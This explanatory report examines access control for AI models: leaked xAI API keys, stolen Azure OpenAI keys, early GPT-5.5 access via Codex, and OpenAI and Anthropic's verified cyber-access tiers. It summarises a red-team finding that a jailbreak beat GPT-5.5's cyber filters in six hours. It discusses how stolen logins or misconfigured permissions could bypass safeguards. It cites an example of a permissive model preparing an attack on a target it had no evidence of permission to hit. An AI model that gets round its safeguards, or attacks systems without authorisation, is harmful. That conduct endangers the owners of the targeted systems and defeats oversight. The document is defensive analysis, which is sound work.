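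A company that uses short-lived tokens also needs a safe way to replace them. If a program gets each new token by presenting a permanent secret, a developer can accidentally upload that secret instead of a token. The company can avoid this by issuing tokens only after an employee logs in, perhaps with a hardware security key.

Without automatic expiry, leaked keys tend to stay valid. GitGuardian tracked valid secrets it detected in 2022 and found that 64% still worked four years later. GitGuardian attributes this to fear of breaking running software, since every program that uses a key must switch to the new one when it is replaced. xAI's *Security* help page advises customers to replace keys regularly, and a setup guide from the software company Celigo shows that customers can now choose an expiry date when they create a key.

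A small script rarely needs more than one or two models, and if the March key had allowed only a public one, the leak would not have exposed any unreleased models. xAI's *Using Management API* describes keys limited to named models, as well as a wildcard setting that allows every model available to the team. The guide describes the current system, and xAI may not have offered these restrictions in March 2025.

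Elez's key may have had a wildcard permission, which would explain why it could call a model that was only four days old when he uploaded the key. Otherwise, somebody must have given the key access to that model within those four days.

According to the same guide, customers can set a rate limit for each key, and the guide's example is 100 requests a minute. At that rate, a stranger could have sent about 8.5 million requests in 59 days, so a rate limit offers little protection if nobody cancels the key.

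A network restriction would have stopped most strangers from using either key. With this restriction, the server accepts a staff key only from the company's own network or from registered addresses, as OpenAI requires for GPT-6 Cyber. The server would refuse a stranger who copied the key from GitHub, even if the key never expired and allowed every model. The rule is inconvenient for employees who travel or use cloud computers with changing addresses, but they can connect through the company's network first. That inconvenience seems reasonable for unreleased models, which have few legitimate users. xAI's guide lists restrictions by model and endpoint but none by network.

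Secret scanning found both keys, but they were not cancelled promptly after the warnings. GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* describes three kinds of alert. User alerts go to the people who run the repository, and partner alerts go straight to the company that issued the key. Push protection blocks uploads that contain a recognised secret, and GitHub raises the third kind of alert if the programmer overrides the block.

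Partner alerts would have worked best for the March leak, because xAI could have cancelled the key without waiting for its employee to act. OpenAI joined GitHub's partner programme in June 2021, when GitHub (2021) said that finding a key, disabling it and notifying its owner took a few seconds in total. Anthropic joined in August 2024, according to GitHub (2024), and also revokes the keys GitHub forwards.

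GitHub's *Secret Protection expands default pattern support (May 2025)* (2025) lists xAI keys among the secrets GitHub had begun to recognise during the previous month, so its default scanning did not cover them at the time of the March leak. On 22 July, nine days after Elez's upload, *Secret scanning adds validity checks for over 40 secret detectors* (2025) announced that GitHub could test whether a leaked xAI key still worked. GitHub announced push protection for xAI keys in August, in *Secret Protection expands default pattern support and adds additional validators* (2025).

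xAI now says that it works with GitHub's scanning programme, disables leaked keys and emails their owners. It is unclear whether GitHub was already forwarding keys to xAI in July 2025. If it was, the arrangement did not get Elez's key cancelled by the next day.

Automatic cancellation matters because there are too many leaks for people to investigate each one. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than the year before. It also found that GitHub's push protection was more likely to miss keys from newer AI companies. xAI's leak was not unusual, as the *Exposure Report* by the cloud security company Wiz examined 50 leading AI companies and found verified leaks on GitHub at 65% of them.

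In April, GitGuardian spent a few hours looking for an address and waited twelve more for a reply, so a working security contact would have saved less than a day. It could have saved two months only if somebody had used it in March, when GitGuardian's system wrote only to the uploader. The uploader's email address identified the employer, but the system could have copied the company in only if there had been a known address for such reports. Many AI companies have the same weakness. According to SecurityWeek, nearly half of Wiz's warnings either never reached the company or got no response.

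### Stolen customer keys at Microsoft

Businesses can use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. In July 2024, according to Microsoft, its staff noticed somebody using a customer's stolen key to make sexualised images of celebrities. They revoked the key, but keys that other customers had left exposed on a public platform soon appeared on an anonymous message board.

Microsoft sued in December 2024 and announced the case the following month. Masada wrote in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that a court order had let the company seize a website used in the scheme. In February 2025, Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* named four defendants in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The company alleged that they belonged to a network whose members built tools for abusing AI services, resold access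 or made the images.

These keys opened commercial products that the customers were entitled to use, and the harm came from what the intruders made with those products. Limiting each key to named models would have helped only where a customer didn't need the image generator. With the xAI keys, the worry was that strangers could reach private models at all.

xAI also had more control than Microsoft. Microsoft could revoke stolen keys, improve its filters and help customers with their security, but it depended on thousands of outside organisations to keep their keys private. xAI could decide which models its employee's key opened and when the key expired, so the March exposure should have been easier to prevent.

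### Whether anyone else used the xAI keys

xAI did not respond to Krebs's request for comment in May, and it appears to have published no account of either leak. Nobody outside the company can therefore say whether strangers used the private models or what they asked. CPO Magazine raises the question of who else found the March key during its two months online. GitGuardian and Caturegli found it separately, and Microsoft's case shows that criminals were collecting AI keys from public sites in the same period. It is plausible that others found it too, but there is no public evidence that they used it.

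The published findings indicate that a stranger with the key could send prompts to xAI's private models. Carole Winqwist, GitGuardian's marketing chief, told Krebs that an attacker could have tried to alter the model or plant malicious code in the software supply chain, but the findings do not show that the key could change the models or download their weights. It is unknown whether xAI applied its usual filters to the private models.

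xAI's records may not settle the matter. The company's help page says that it deletes API requests and responses after 30 days. If it followed the same rule in 2025, the text of anything a stranger sent before 31 March was already gone when GitGuardian reported the key on 30 April.

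## GPT-5.5 in Codex before it was in the API, April 2026

On Thursday 23 April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying users of ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. The model became available in the company's API the next day. In the meantime, subscribers could send it requests from a program through the service behind Codex, and OpenAI staff had publicly said they supported such use. These subscribers had genuine permission, but their route lay outside the production API. Anyone who used the leaked xAI keys, by contrast, would have been calling an official API with somebody else's permission.

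### The release

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) announced the model for Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers in ChatGPT and Codex, and for Edu and Go subscribers in Codex. GPT-5.5 Pro, a setting of the same model that uses more computing power on each answer, was available only in ChatGPT. OpenAI did not release the model in the API at first, writing that "API deployments require different safeguards" and that it was working with partners and customers on the safety and security requirements for serving the model at scale. It promised API access "very soon" and published the prices in advance. On 24 April it added a note that both versions were available in the API.

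GPT-5.5 was no longer an unreleased model on 23 April, since anyone could buy a subscription and use it, but OpenAI was still withholding API access. Nearly 200 early-access partners had tried the model before the public could.

### Requests from a program, on a subscription

*A pelican for GPT-5.5 via the semi-official Codex backdoor API* (Willison, 2026) describes how the programmer Simon Willison reached GPT-5.5 on release day, before it was in the API. He had an AI coding agent write a plugin for his own command-line tool, which let the tool send prompts to the model under his Codex subscription. Willison tests each new model by asking for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle, preferably through an API because apps add hidden instructions that can affect the result. The first pelican came out "a bit mangled". He got a better one at the highest reasoning setting, which took almost four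 minutes.

Willison expected the plugin to handle attached images, continuing conversations and tool use too, so for one person's work it was close to an ordinary API. It also had near-official support from OpenAI. On 30 March, OpenAI's Romain Huet had written that the company wanted people to use Codex and their ChatGPT subscription "wherever they like", and had listed several outside coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code. Another developer, Jeremy Howard, asked whether OpenAI supported outside use of this particular service. Peter Steinberger, who created the popular open-source agent OpenClaw and had joined OpenAI in February, replied that it did.

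Both men gave permission informally, in social media posts, and neither was talking about GPT-5.5. Huet's list named particular tools, and the plugin was not among them. But Steinberger's answer was general, and OpenAI had published the source code of its Codex command-line program. "Semi-official" seems about right for the route. Nothing about the account or the model was irregular, since Willison used his own login to reach a model that his plan included.

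He already had preview access to GPT-5.5, so his success alone does not prove that every subscriber's requests went through that day. But he wrote the plugin for anyone with a Codex subscription, and nothing in his description suggests that it relied on that access.

### What "different safeguards" could mean

OpenAI did not list the safeguards on 23 April. The best guide to them is its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which the company updated to cover the API safeguards when it opened the API.

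The clearest difference is who is behind an account. A ChatGPT account normally belongs to one person, so OpenAI can judge that person by their past use. If an account passes a set level of cyber risk, software or staff may review it, and OpenAI may then watch it more closely, restrict it or ban it. An API account can carry prompts from thousands of people who use another company's app, which mixes their histories together. OpenAI asks for end-user identifiers so that it can tell these users apart.

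OpenAI also made special arrangements with API customers who do a lot of security work or serve programmers. Under these arrangements, either OpenAI keeps the content that its classifiers flag as a severe cyber risk, or the customer shares information about threats. Keeping flagged content presumably matters most for customers with zero data retention. Most other customers stayed on the existing terms.

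This is the closest OpenAI came to giving a reason for the delay. But it never said that these arrangements were unfinished on 23 April, and one day is too short to build much. It may have been waiting for a few partners to agree, or launching in stages.

A test of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards helps explain why OpenAI would care about tracing people. A fast classifier picks out text about cybersecurity, and a slower model then decides whether to block the answer. The UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to find a jailbreak that defeated the safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. If a skilled attacker can beat a filter in a working day, preventing misuse depends heavily on noticing the attacker and closing the account, which is harder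 when the attacker reaches the model through a customer's app.

OpenAI also mentioned serving the model "at scale", but did not say whether its concern was misuse or computing capacity. Bulk use of an API is cheap. At the announced prices of $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, 10,000 requests with 5,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens each would cost $550, or $275 in the half-price batch mode. A subscriber would run into the plan's usage limits, whereas an API customer can usually pay for more.

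The remaining differences are real, but their link to the April delay is inferred. Automation is the weakest explanation, because Codex is also an agent that works through long tasks alone. OpenAI did tighten its rules for GPT-5.5 because the model could search for software flaws on a large scale with little supervision, but it applied them in the apps too, to everyone outside its programme for verified defenders. It also started the looser access for those defenders in Codex.

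Hidden instructions are a better candidate. In an app, the company writes the standing instructions that steer the model, but API customers write much of this text themselves. For example, OpenAI supplies a policy on when GPT-5.5 must ask the user for confirmation while operating a computer, and developers who use the API can change it. They might make it stricter, or carelessly drop confirmations that a ChatGPT user would have seen.

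The app can also limit the effects of the model's actions. OpenAI describes the Codex sandbox, which confines the agent's work, as separate from the API's cybersecurity safeguards, and it advises API customers who do sensitive security work to build their own checks. This separation hardly matters for drawings of pelicans, but it determines which protections cover a plugin like Willison's. Any protection on OpenAI's servers would still apply to his requests, but one inside the Codex program would not, because he was not running that program.

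An API customer can also resell access, and OpenAI may never learn who the buyers are. The company acted on this six months later. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026), services that let other people use OpenAI's models directly have needed its approval since 20 November, though apps that only build a model into their own features don't need it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) adds that approved services must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations.

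*OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives an example of the problem. The reseller b.ai, founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun, has more than two million users and lets customers sign in with a blockchain account and pay anonymously. If one of them misuses a GPT model, OpenAI can see little beyond the fact that b.ai sent the request. Under the new rule, a user banned by one service is supposed to stay banned at the others, which is difficult when nobody knows the user's name.

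Huxiu also reports that some resellers draw on pools of cheap accounts and charge 5% to 30% of the official price. If those pools include subscriptions, app access can be resold too, which narrows the difference between one known user in the app and many unknown users behind the API. The evidence shows that OpenAI regarded resale as a safety matter by October, but not that resale delayed the API in April.

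### What the delay still restricted

The delay in opening the API mainly held back businesses. A company that wanted to put GPT-5.5 into a product for its own customers had no supported way to do so. OpenAI staff had encouraged outside tools, but their statements covered people using their own subscriptions. Those people could automate the model from the first day, and OpenAI did not claim that the delay was meant to stop them.

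Some features also had to wait for the API. The context window, the amount of text the model can consider at once, was 400,000 tokens in Codex, and OpenAI planned 1 million for the API. Batch processing was an API feature. GPT-5.5 Pro was not in Codex, so programs could not reach that model through the Codex service.

The delay lasted a day. Willison (2026), in *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, noted early on 25 April that the model was in the API and that OpenAI was telling developers to treat it as a new family of models, not a drop-in replacement. Few businesses would have moved a working product onto it within 24 hours anyway. As a safety measure, such a short delay can have prevented very little. But if OpenAI was waiting to get its arrangements for large customers in place, the delay let it do so before opening the API.

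### Anthropic's rule for the same kind of use

Three weeks earlier, by contrast, Anthropic had stopped letting subscribers on its Pro and Max plans use their plan's allowance in OpenClaw. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026), the change took effect on 4 April, and Anthropic said other outside tools would follow. Subscribers could still use the same model in OpenClaw, at a different price, if they paid for extra usage or supplied an API key.

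Anthropic's reason was capacity. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said that the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" and that the company was giving priority to customers of its own products and API. The Next Web estimated that a full day of OpenClaw would cost $1,000 to $5,000 at API prices, while a Max plan cost $200 a month. Those figures must describe extreme cases, because the article also cites analysts who thought heavy users were getting usage worth a little over five times what they paid.

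Steinberger explained the block differently, accusing Anthropic of copying popular features into its own closed product and then locking out open source. He worked for a competitor by then, and the block came within weeks of his move, but Anthropic did have a capacity problem. In May, Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) described the company as struggling to find enough computing power. It compared a person, who might send a few hundred prompts a day at most, with a coding agent, which can send thousands.

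OpenAI said it allowed outside tools because people should be able to use their subscriptions where they wanted. It also had a commercial motive. Willison thought OpenAI had seen the chance of "an easy karma win" after Anthropic's block, and in May it offered new business customers two months of free Codex. Both companies were deciding who should pay for heavy use, and neither argued in these statements that outside tools made its models more dangerous.

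Anthropic has since softened its position. In May it announced that subscribers could again use third-party apps on paid plans, with a separate monthly credit. It then shelved the credit, and *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* has stated since 15 June that these apps draw on a subscriber's normal limits. In October Anthropic added monthly API credits to some plans.

Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* still reserves subscription logins for ordinary use of the company's own apps. Developers may not offer a Claude login inside their products, handle their users' login details or route requests through their users' plans. This is hard to reconcile with the help page. Perhaps Anthropic tolerates a person running an outside tool on their own plan but objects to a business built on other people's plans, though it doesn't state that distinction.

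The hypothetical company in the first section checked the account, the model and the route. Anthropic's rule also covers the program that sends the request. This is harder to enforce because the login is genuine whichever program uses it, and the subscriber has paid for the model.

### Names in the Codex menu

On 22 April, the day before the release, some Codex users on Pro accounts reportedly found unfamiliar entries in the model menu. PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, published a screenshot from social media and listed the names: GPT-5.5, oai-2.1, arcanine and several versions of glacier-alpha. The entries soon disappeared.

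The site also repeats claims that some people got prompts through in time. One developer said GPT-5.5 had taken three minutes to fix a problem that had already taken up four hours. Another said they had used it to design a web page. The posts are anonymous, and PiunikaWeb quotes no confirmation from OpenAI. When GPT-5.5 came out the next day, the site declared the rumours "completely accurate". The launch confirmed one of the names and the release date, but not that anyone had used the model on 22 April or that the other names were real.

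A menu only lists options, so the server should still check whether the user has permission to use the chosen model. It might refuse the request, answer with that model, or quietly pass the request to a different one. OpenAI already does something similar when it sends risky requests to an older model. If the server switched models, the user would see a good answer under the name GPT-5.5 and reasonably believe that GPT-5.5 had written it. The user can't determine which model answered from an impression that it is fast or good at design, but OpenAI could from its logs.

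If the server did answer, OpenAI showed the names to the wrong people and failed to check their permission. Only the missing permission check would have given anyone access, and removing the names from the menu would not fix that.

The users would have done little wrong. They logged in to their own accounts and chose an option in an official app, so they had good reason to think they were allowed to use the model, even if the company hadn't meant to show it to them. In Bloomberg's account of Mythos Preview, by contrast, a contractor and some friends went looking for a model that nobody had offered them and tried to avoid being noticed.

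Some people speculated that OpenAI had leaked the names on purpose to build excitement, but there is no evidence for this. The idea has some appeal because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was hinting at a Thursday release the same day. But accidents are also common shortly before a launch, when engineers are busy adding the new model to the app.

### A code name on a public comparison site

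Companies sometimes let the public try an unreleased model on purpose. In August 2025 an image model called "nano-banana" appeared on LMArena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, compare results from two unnamed models and vote for the better one before the site reveals the names. Its photo editing soon impressed visitors, and many guessed that Google had made it. On 26 August Google released it as Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and acknowledged the nickname.

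Such a test gives the developer opinions from people who don't know whose model they are judging. It also lets strangers use the model without an account at the company that made it, but they have little control over when they get it. Before nano-banana's release, visitors could not select it and had to wait for the site to assign it to them. If a site picks two different models at random from a pool of 20, each model appears in a tenth of the comparisons, so someone who wanted 100 results from one model would need about 1,000 tries. An enthusiast could tolerate that, but it would be a nuisance for anyone planning large-scale misuse.

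People on LMArena used the model before they saw its name and learned little from the name, whereas people in Codex saw the name in the menu and may never have used the model.

Access to a model outside the production API is still authorised if the company meant to let that person use that model in that way. Google let the public edit photographs with nano-banana before it offered the model to its API customers, and Willison's requests to GPT-5.5 were legitimate for much the same reason. However, a few posts by OpenAI staff are rather limited evidence of what the company intended.

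## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Fable and Mythos

OpenAI and Anthropic both let security specialists apply for models with looser filters. OpenAI started its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, shortly after building its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, according to *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names. Anyone can buy Claude Fable, while Claude Mythos has fewer restrictions and is open only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. These programmes give formal permission to a particular customer for a particular kind of work, unlike the social media posts that allowed outside tools to use Codex subscriptions.

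### Why it helps a filter to know who is asking

A request for code that exploits a known flaw may come from a criminal or from an engineer checking that a repair worked. The wording can be identical, so a filter that processes only the request has to treat both people the same way.

Suppose 100 of every 100,000 cybersecurity requests are malicious, and a filter blocks 95% of those and 2% of the legitimate ones. It blocks 95 malicious requests and 1,998 legitimate ones, or about 21 legitimate requests for each malicious one. If malicious requests are ten times rarer among verified users, the same filter blocks about 210 of their legitimate requests for each malicious one. These figures are invented, but they show why a company might loosen the filter for verified users. A malicious user who passes verification would then get more help than an unverified user would.

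Once the server has identified the account, it can look up which protections apply. The company can make the classifier less sensitive, allow extra topics, or send the request to a version of the model trained to refuse less. Changing the classifier is quicker, but it leaves the model's trained refusals in place. OpenAI has used both methods.

### OpenAI's three levels in May 2026

In April OpenAI added tiers to its programme, and the highest gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on sensitive security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic, which was then giving only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI was trying to reach many more defenders while keeping attackers out by verifying identities.

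OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (7 May 2026) set out three levels of access. Anyone who could use GPT-5.5 got the default level, with the standard safeguards. This level covered ordinary programming and, according to a help page that OpenAI updated later, security work such as reviewing code, fixing flaws and thinking through how someone might attack a system.

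Individuals and organisations that OpenAI had vetted could use GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access, which was the same model with classifiers that blocked less. These users could get help finding and ranking vulnerabilities, analysing malicious software, working out what a compiled program does, and checking that a patch works. OpenAI recommended this level of access for most security teams.

GPT-5.5-Cyber was a separate model that OpenAI offered in a limited preview to defenders of critical infrastructure. It was for people authorised to test an organisation's security by attacking its systems, and it came with stronger verification and closer control of accounts. OpenAI had trained it mainly to refuse fewer requests. It was not meant to be much better at security work than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI did not expect it to score higher on every cybersecurity test.

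OpenAI said Trusted Access still blocked stealing credentials, hiding from defenders, keeping a secret foothold in a system, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems.

Applicants had to describe their organisation, its security skills and the work they planned. OpenAI reviewed each request, and paying for a contract did not guarantee approval. Approved customers could use the access only for internal work, on systems they owned or had explicit permission to test, and could not resell it or build it into a product for others.

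OpenAI illustrated the levels with two requests. In the first, a user asked for a working demonstration of a published flaw to test a fix. At the default level, the system flagged the chat, or the model declined and offered safer help, such as a tool that checks for affected versions. With Trusted Access, the model built the demonstration. In the second, a user asked the model to run the demonstration against a live machine. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declined and offered to help check the user's own machines. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the attack and reported that it had worked against a local test service.

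OpenAI chose these examples to explain the scheme, so they are weak evidence of how often each level refuses in practice. But they show how much depends on approval. The user in the second example named a target without evidence of permission to attack it, and the most permissive model went ahead. OpenAI acknowledged that wider access would require more confidence about who was using a model, which systems they were targeting and whether anyone had authorised the work.

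### The levels by late 2026

In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and introduced a new specialist model, in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Blue is for everyday defensive work, and Red is for authorised attacks and advanced research on vulnerabilities. Individuals can apply only for Blue, though a few have Red as an exception. OpenAI now varies the safeguards by model as well as by tier:

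| Model | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Usually standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
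| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

An exception applies to Blue users whose organisation also has Red approval. Customers who already had GPT-5.5-Cyber can keep it until OpenAI removes it from the API on 1 February 2027.

The newest models therefore require the stricter approval. GPT-6 Cyber has the strictest requirements. OpenAI rates it Critical for cybersecurity under its framework for severe risks, and gives GPT-5.6 Cyber the lower rating of High. Before the first Astra model was released, Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

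After a customer is approved, an owner of its organisation still has to enable the access for particular staff or for a particular API project. Staff who sign in to Codex through ChatGPT must also switch it on before sending a request. This is the deny-by-default rule of the hypothetical company in the first section, applied to the looser filters. An employee who never needs them does not get them just because a colleague does.

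### Why a password was no longer enough

An approved account is a target for theft because whoever steals it also gets its looser filters. For this reason, OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) announced that individual members of Trusted Access who used the company's most capable and permissive models would have to turn on a setting from 1 June 2026. The setting replaces the password with a passkey or a physical security key.

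Phishing means tricking people into entering their login details on a fake website. Users send their password to the site, so the attacker can read it and use it on the real one. Users also type in texted codes, which the attacker can pass on before they expire.

With a passkey, the user has no secret to type. When the user registers, a device creates two matching keys, keeps the private one and gives the website the public one. At each login, the website sends a new random message. The device signs it with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. The signature is valid only for that message and that website's address, so a fake site cannot use it to log in to the real one.

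Many passkeys are stored in a phone or a password manager, which may copy them to the user's other devices. A hardware key is a small physical device that stores the private key. Nobody can copy the private key remotely, as FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* explains, so a thief would normally need the device.

OpenAI also disabled account recovery by email and text message under this setting, because an attacker who controlled the user's phone number could get around the passkey by claiming to have lost it. The setting shortens login sessions and alerts the user to new logins. OpenAI's support staff can't restore access, so someone who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently.

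The June rule allowed passkeys stored on phones and computers. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) told individual members to get hardware-backed passkeys by 1 September or go back to default access. OpenAI now says existing users had to comply by 1 October. Members need two secure ways to sign in, including at least one certified physical key that cannot be copied. OpenAI checks the key's model when a member registers it.

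Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes the hardware key from the identity check at enrolment, which OpenAI runs through the company Persona. The identity check connects a real person to the account but can't show who logs in a month later, so OpenAI also needs the hardware key to protect later logins. The key can't replace the identity check, because it doesn't show whether its owner is honest.

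From the start, organisations could instead attest that their single sign-on, which gives employees one company login for many services, already included phishing-resistant authentication. This makes sense for a large company, which can manage its employees' keys itself and cut off departing employees in one step. But an attestation is only the customer's word, and the announcement did not say that OpenAI would check it. OpenAI now requires organisations to enforce single sign-on wherever they use Daybreak Red.

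### Programs that cannot touch a key

Security teams often run programs that scan new code automatically, perhaps at night when nobody is there to touch a hardware key. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* describes two problems with requiring such a key for API access. An authorised person has to be present at least once, which could cause outages. And if the key is not needed for every request, an attacker can steal the session or credential that the program uses in between.

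OpenAI accepts the second risk and limits it in other ways. Programs use an API key from an approved project, and keys from other projects do not carry the same access. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the default project in an account cannot have Daybreak. Customers must keep an approved project for internal security work, separate from anything that serves their own customers.

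Requiring requests to come from registered network addresses adds protection, but the onboarding guide describes this requirement only for GPT-6 Cyber. A leaked API key for the other models could be more useful to a thief, even if staff have hardware keys.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and introduced the Fable name in June, when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the same underlying model as Fable 5 "with the safeguards lifted in some areas". It at first offered Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing as an upgrade to Mythos Preview. The arrangement continued with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

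When Fable's safeguards flag a request, most Claude apps automatically send it to a less capable model, so in many cases the user still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Opus 4.8 as the fallback for cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 for biology requests. API customers have to set up the fallback themselves.

After the launch, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the public model could now help people find vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. Requests for penetration testing (simulated attacks on a system) and for scans of compiled programs still went to Opus.

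For most work, Fable and Mythos are nearly the same. On a test of scientific tasks that an AI does by itself, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks on which Fable's safeguards stepped in. It gives results on the cybersecurity tests only for Mythos 5.2. The two products cost the same, but customers must qualify for Mythos.

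Security teams apply through the Cyber Verification Program. Its three tiers also offer reduced filters on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and Glasswing members move to the Specialized Access tier. Life scientists apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. It gives them safeguards suited to professional research and leaves all other safeguards in place.

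Access to Mythos has depended on an applicant's country, not just on whether Anthropic considers the applicant generally trustworthy. In September, only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit others. Three months earlier, a government order had barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### Why so much depends on permission checks

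Fable has the same weights as Mythos, so Anthropic can't rely on it being a weaker model to protect the public. Instead, classifiers intervene in Fable to keep the public from using the dangerous abilities, and Anthropic's servers refuse requests for Mythos from accounts without permission.

These barriers fail in different ways. Someone who wants Fable to write an exploit has to get past the classifiers with each new request, and every attempt gives Anthropic another chance to notice. The main barrier to misusing Mythos is getting permission to use it, which can happen through a false application, a stolen login or a mistake in the settings. After that, the looser classifiers let exploit requests through, and only the remaining filters, the model's own refusals and later monitoring can stop them. The contractor who reached Mythos Preview in April reportedly benefited from this kind of gap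 in permissions.

The server also has to check which filters each account may relax, because a biologist approved for Mythos doesn't need looser cybersecurity filters, and a network engineer doesn't need looser biology filters. In the hypothetical company from the first section, this would add a fourth condition to account, model and route. With two areas where filters can be relaxed, an account can have neither, either or both, so each entry that permits Mythos has four possible versions. If an administrator saves time by granting both to someone who needs only one, anyone who steals the account will get looser filters in two areas instead of one.

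OpenAI's scheme has a milder form of the same weakness. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access was also the public model with different filters. GPT-5.5-Cyber was a separate, more permissive model that OpenAI could withhold entirely, but anyone who got into an account with access could still use it.

### Stored prompts as a condition of access

Fable and Mythos customers must also normally accept Anthropic's 30-day storage of prompts and answers. This could matter more than the price to a customer with a confidentiality duty. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned that safety monitoring was now closely linked to possible government access to the data.

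Anthropic has a stronger case for applying the rule to Mythos than to Fable, because Mythos has looser filters and relies more on later review. But Fable, the public version, has far more users, so Anthropic has a reason to apply the rule to both.

In response to complaints, Anthropic developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers. The text stays on cloud storage that the customer controls, where automated systems check it. By default, the customer's own staff do any human review. This should work well when a single employee misuses the model or a thief takes over an employee's account. It seems weaker when the customer itself is dishonest, since the reviewers would be its own employees, though Anthropic would still have the automated checks.

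Anthropic began rolling out the system in stages in the autumn. Until it is ready, eligible Fable customers keep their exemption from storage. Some members of the Cyber Verification Program who already had zero retention can also keep it for Mythos 5.2. That exception is hard to reconcile with the reason for the rule, because these customers have looser filters and Anthropic has no stored text to review. Anthropic presumably trusts them more than most customers, but it is less likely to find out if it is wrong about one of them.

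Approval for OpenAI's Daybreak does not include zero retention, which customers have to request separately. To use GPT-6 Cyber in a project with zero retention, they generally also have to set up Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's system for safety checks on zero-retention traffic.

### Approved users who lie or lose their accounts

Identity checks can't establish what somebody intends to do. A criminal with a real passport and a plausible job might pass, an honest researcher might later sell access, and an approved company might hire the wrong person. This last risk is greater at a large company, because the developer approves the company and leaves it to choose the users.

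Hardware keys make it much harder to steal a login remotely, but they don't protect against dishonest members. Malicious software on a member's computer could still take over a session after login. Shorter sessions give a thief less time but don't remove the risk.

The companies say they combine verification with other safeguards. OpenAI still blocks some requests from approved users, monitors for suspicious activity and can suspend access. Criminals also risk more by misusing a verified account than an anonymous one, because OpenAI knows who they are and they cannot replace the account as easily. This probably deters ordinary criminals more than it deters a foreign intelligence service, which can supply convincing identities and replace them.

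Verification can also go wrong through no fault of the user. After correcting a technical error in its verification process, OpenAI recently removed Daybreak Blue access from some individuals and asked them to apply again. It apologised for the disruption but did not say whether the error had let in people who should have failed verification.

### Defenders who do not qualify

A hospital's only computer technician or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may need help more than a bank with a hundred security staff, but the bank will find it much easier to pass a business check, run single sign-on and assign someone to deal with OpenAI's account team. Forrester adds that hardware keys cost money to buy and replace, can be awkward for people with limited vision or dexterity, and may be unavailable in some countries. OpenAI also does not offer Daybreak in every region.

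OpenAI has lowered some of these barriers. It arranged cheaper security keys with Yubico, and individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue without an employer. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* offers $1 billion in subsidised access, along with training and technical help. However, the subsidy doesn't change who is eligible. An individual with Blue gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but only the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Sol, and normally can't apply for Red. Small defenders therefore work with older models than larger organisations do.

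Anthropic lets some defenders benefit from Mythos without giving them direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that business customers could scan their code with the model through a product called Claude Security, and that security companies would build it into their own tools. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for protecting open-source software. A scanning product is safer to offer widely than an open-ended chat because the developer decides what the model does and the customer mostly receives a list of flaws. It suits routine checks better than unusual problems it wasn't designed for.

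### When filters stop the people under attack

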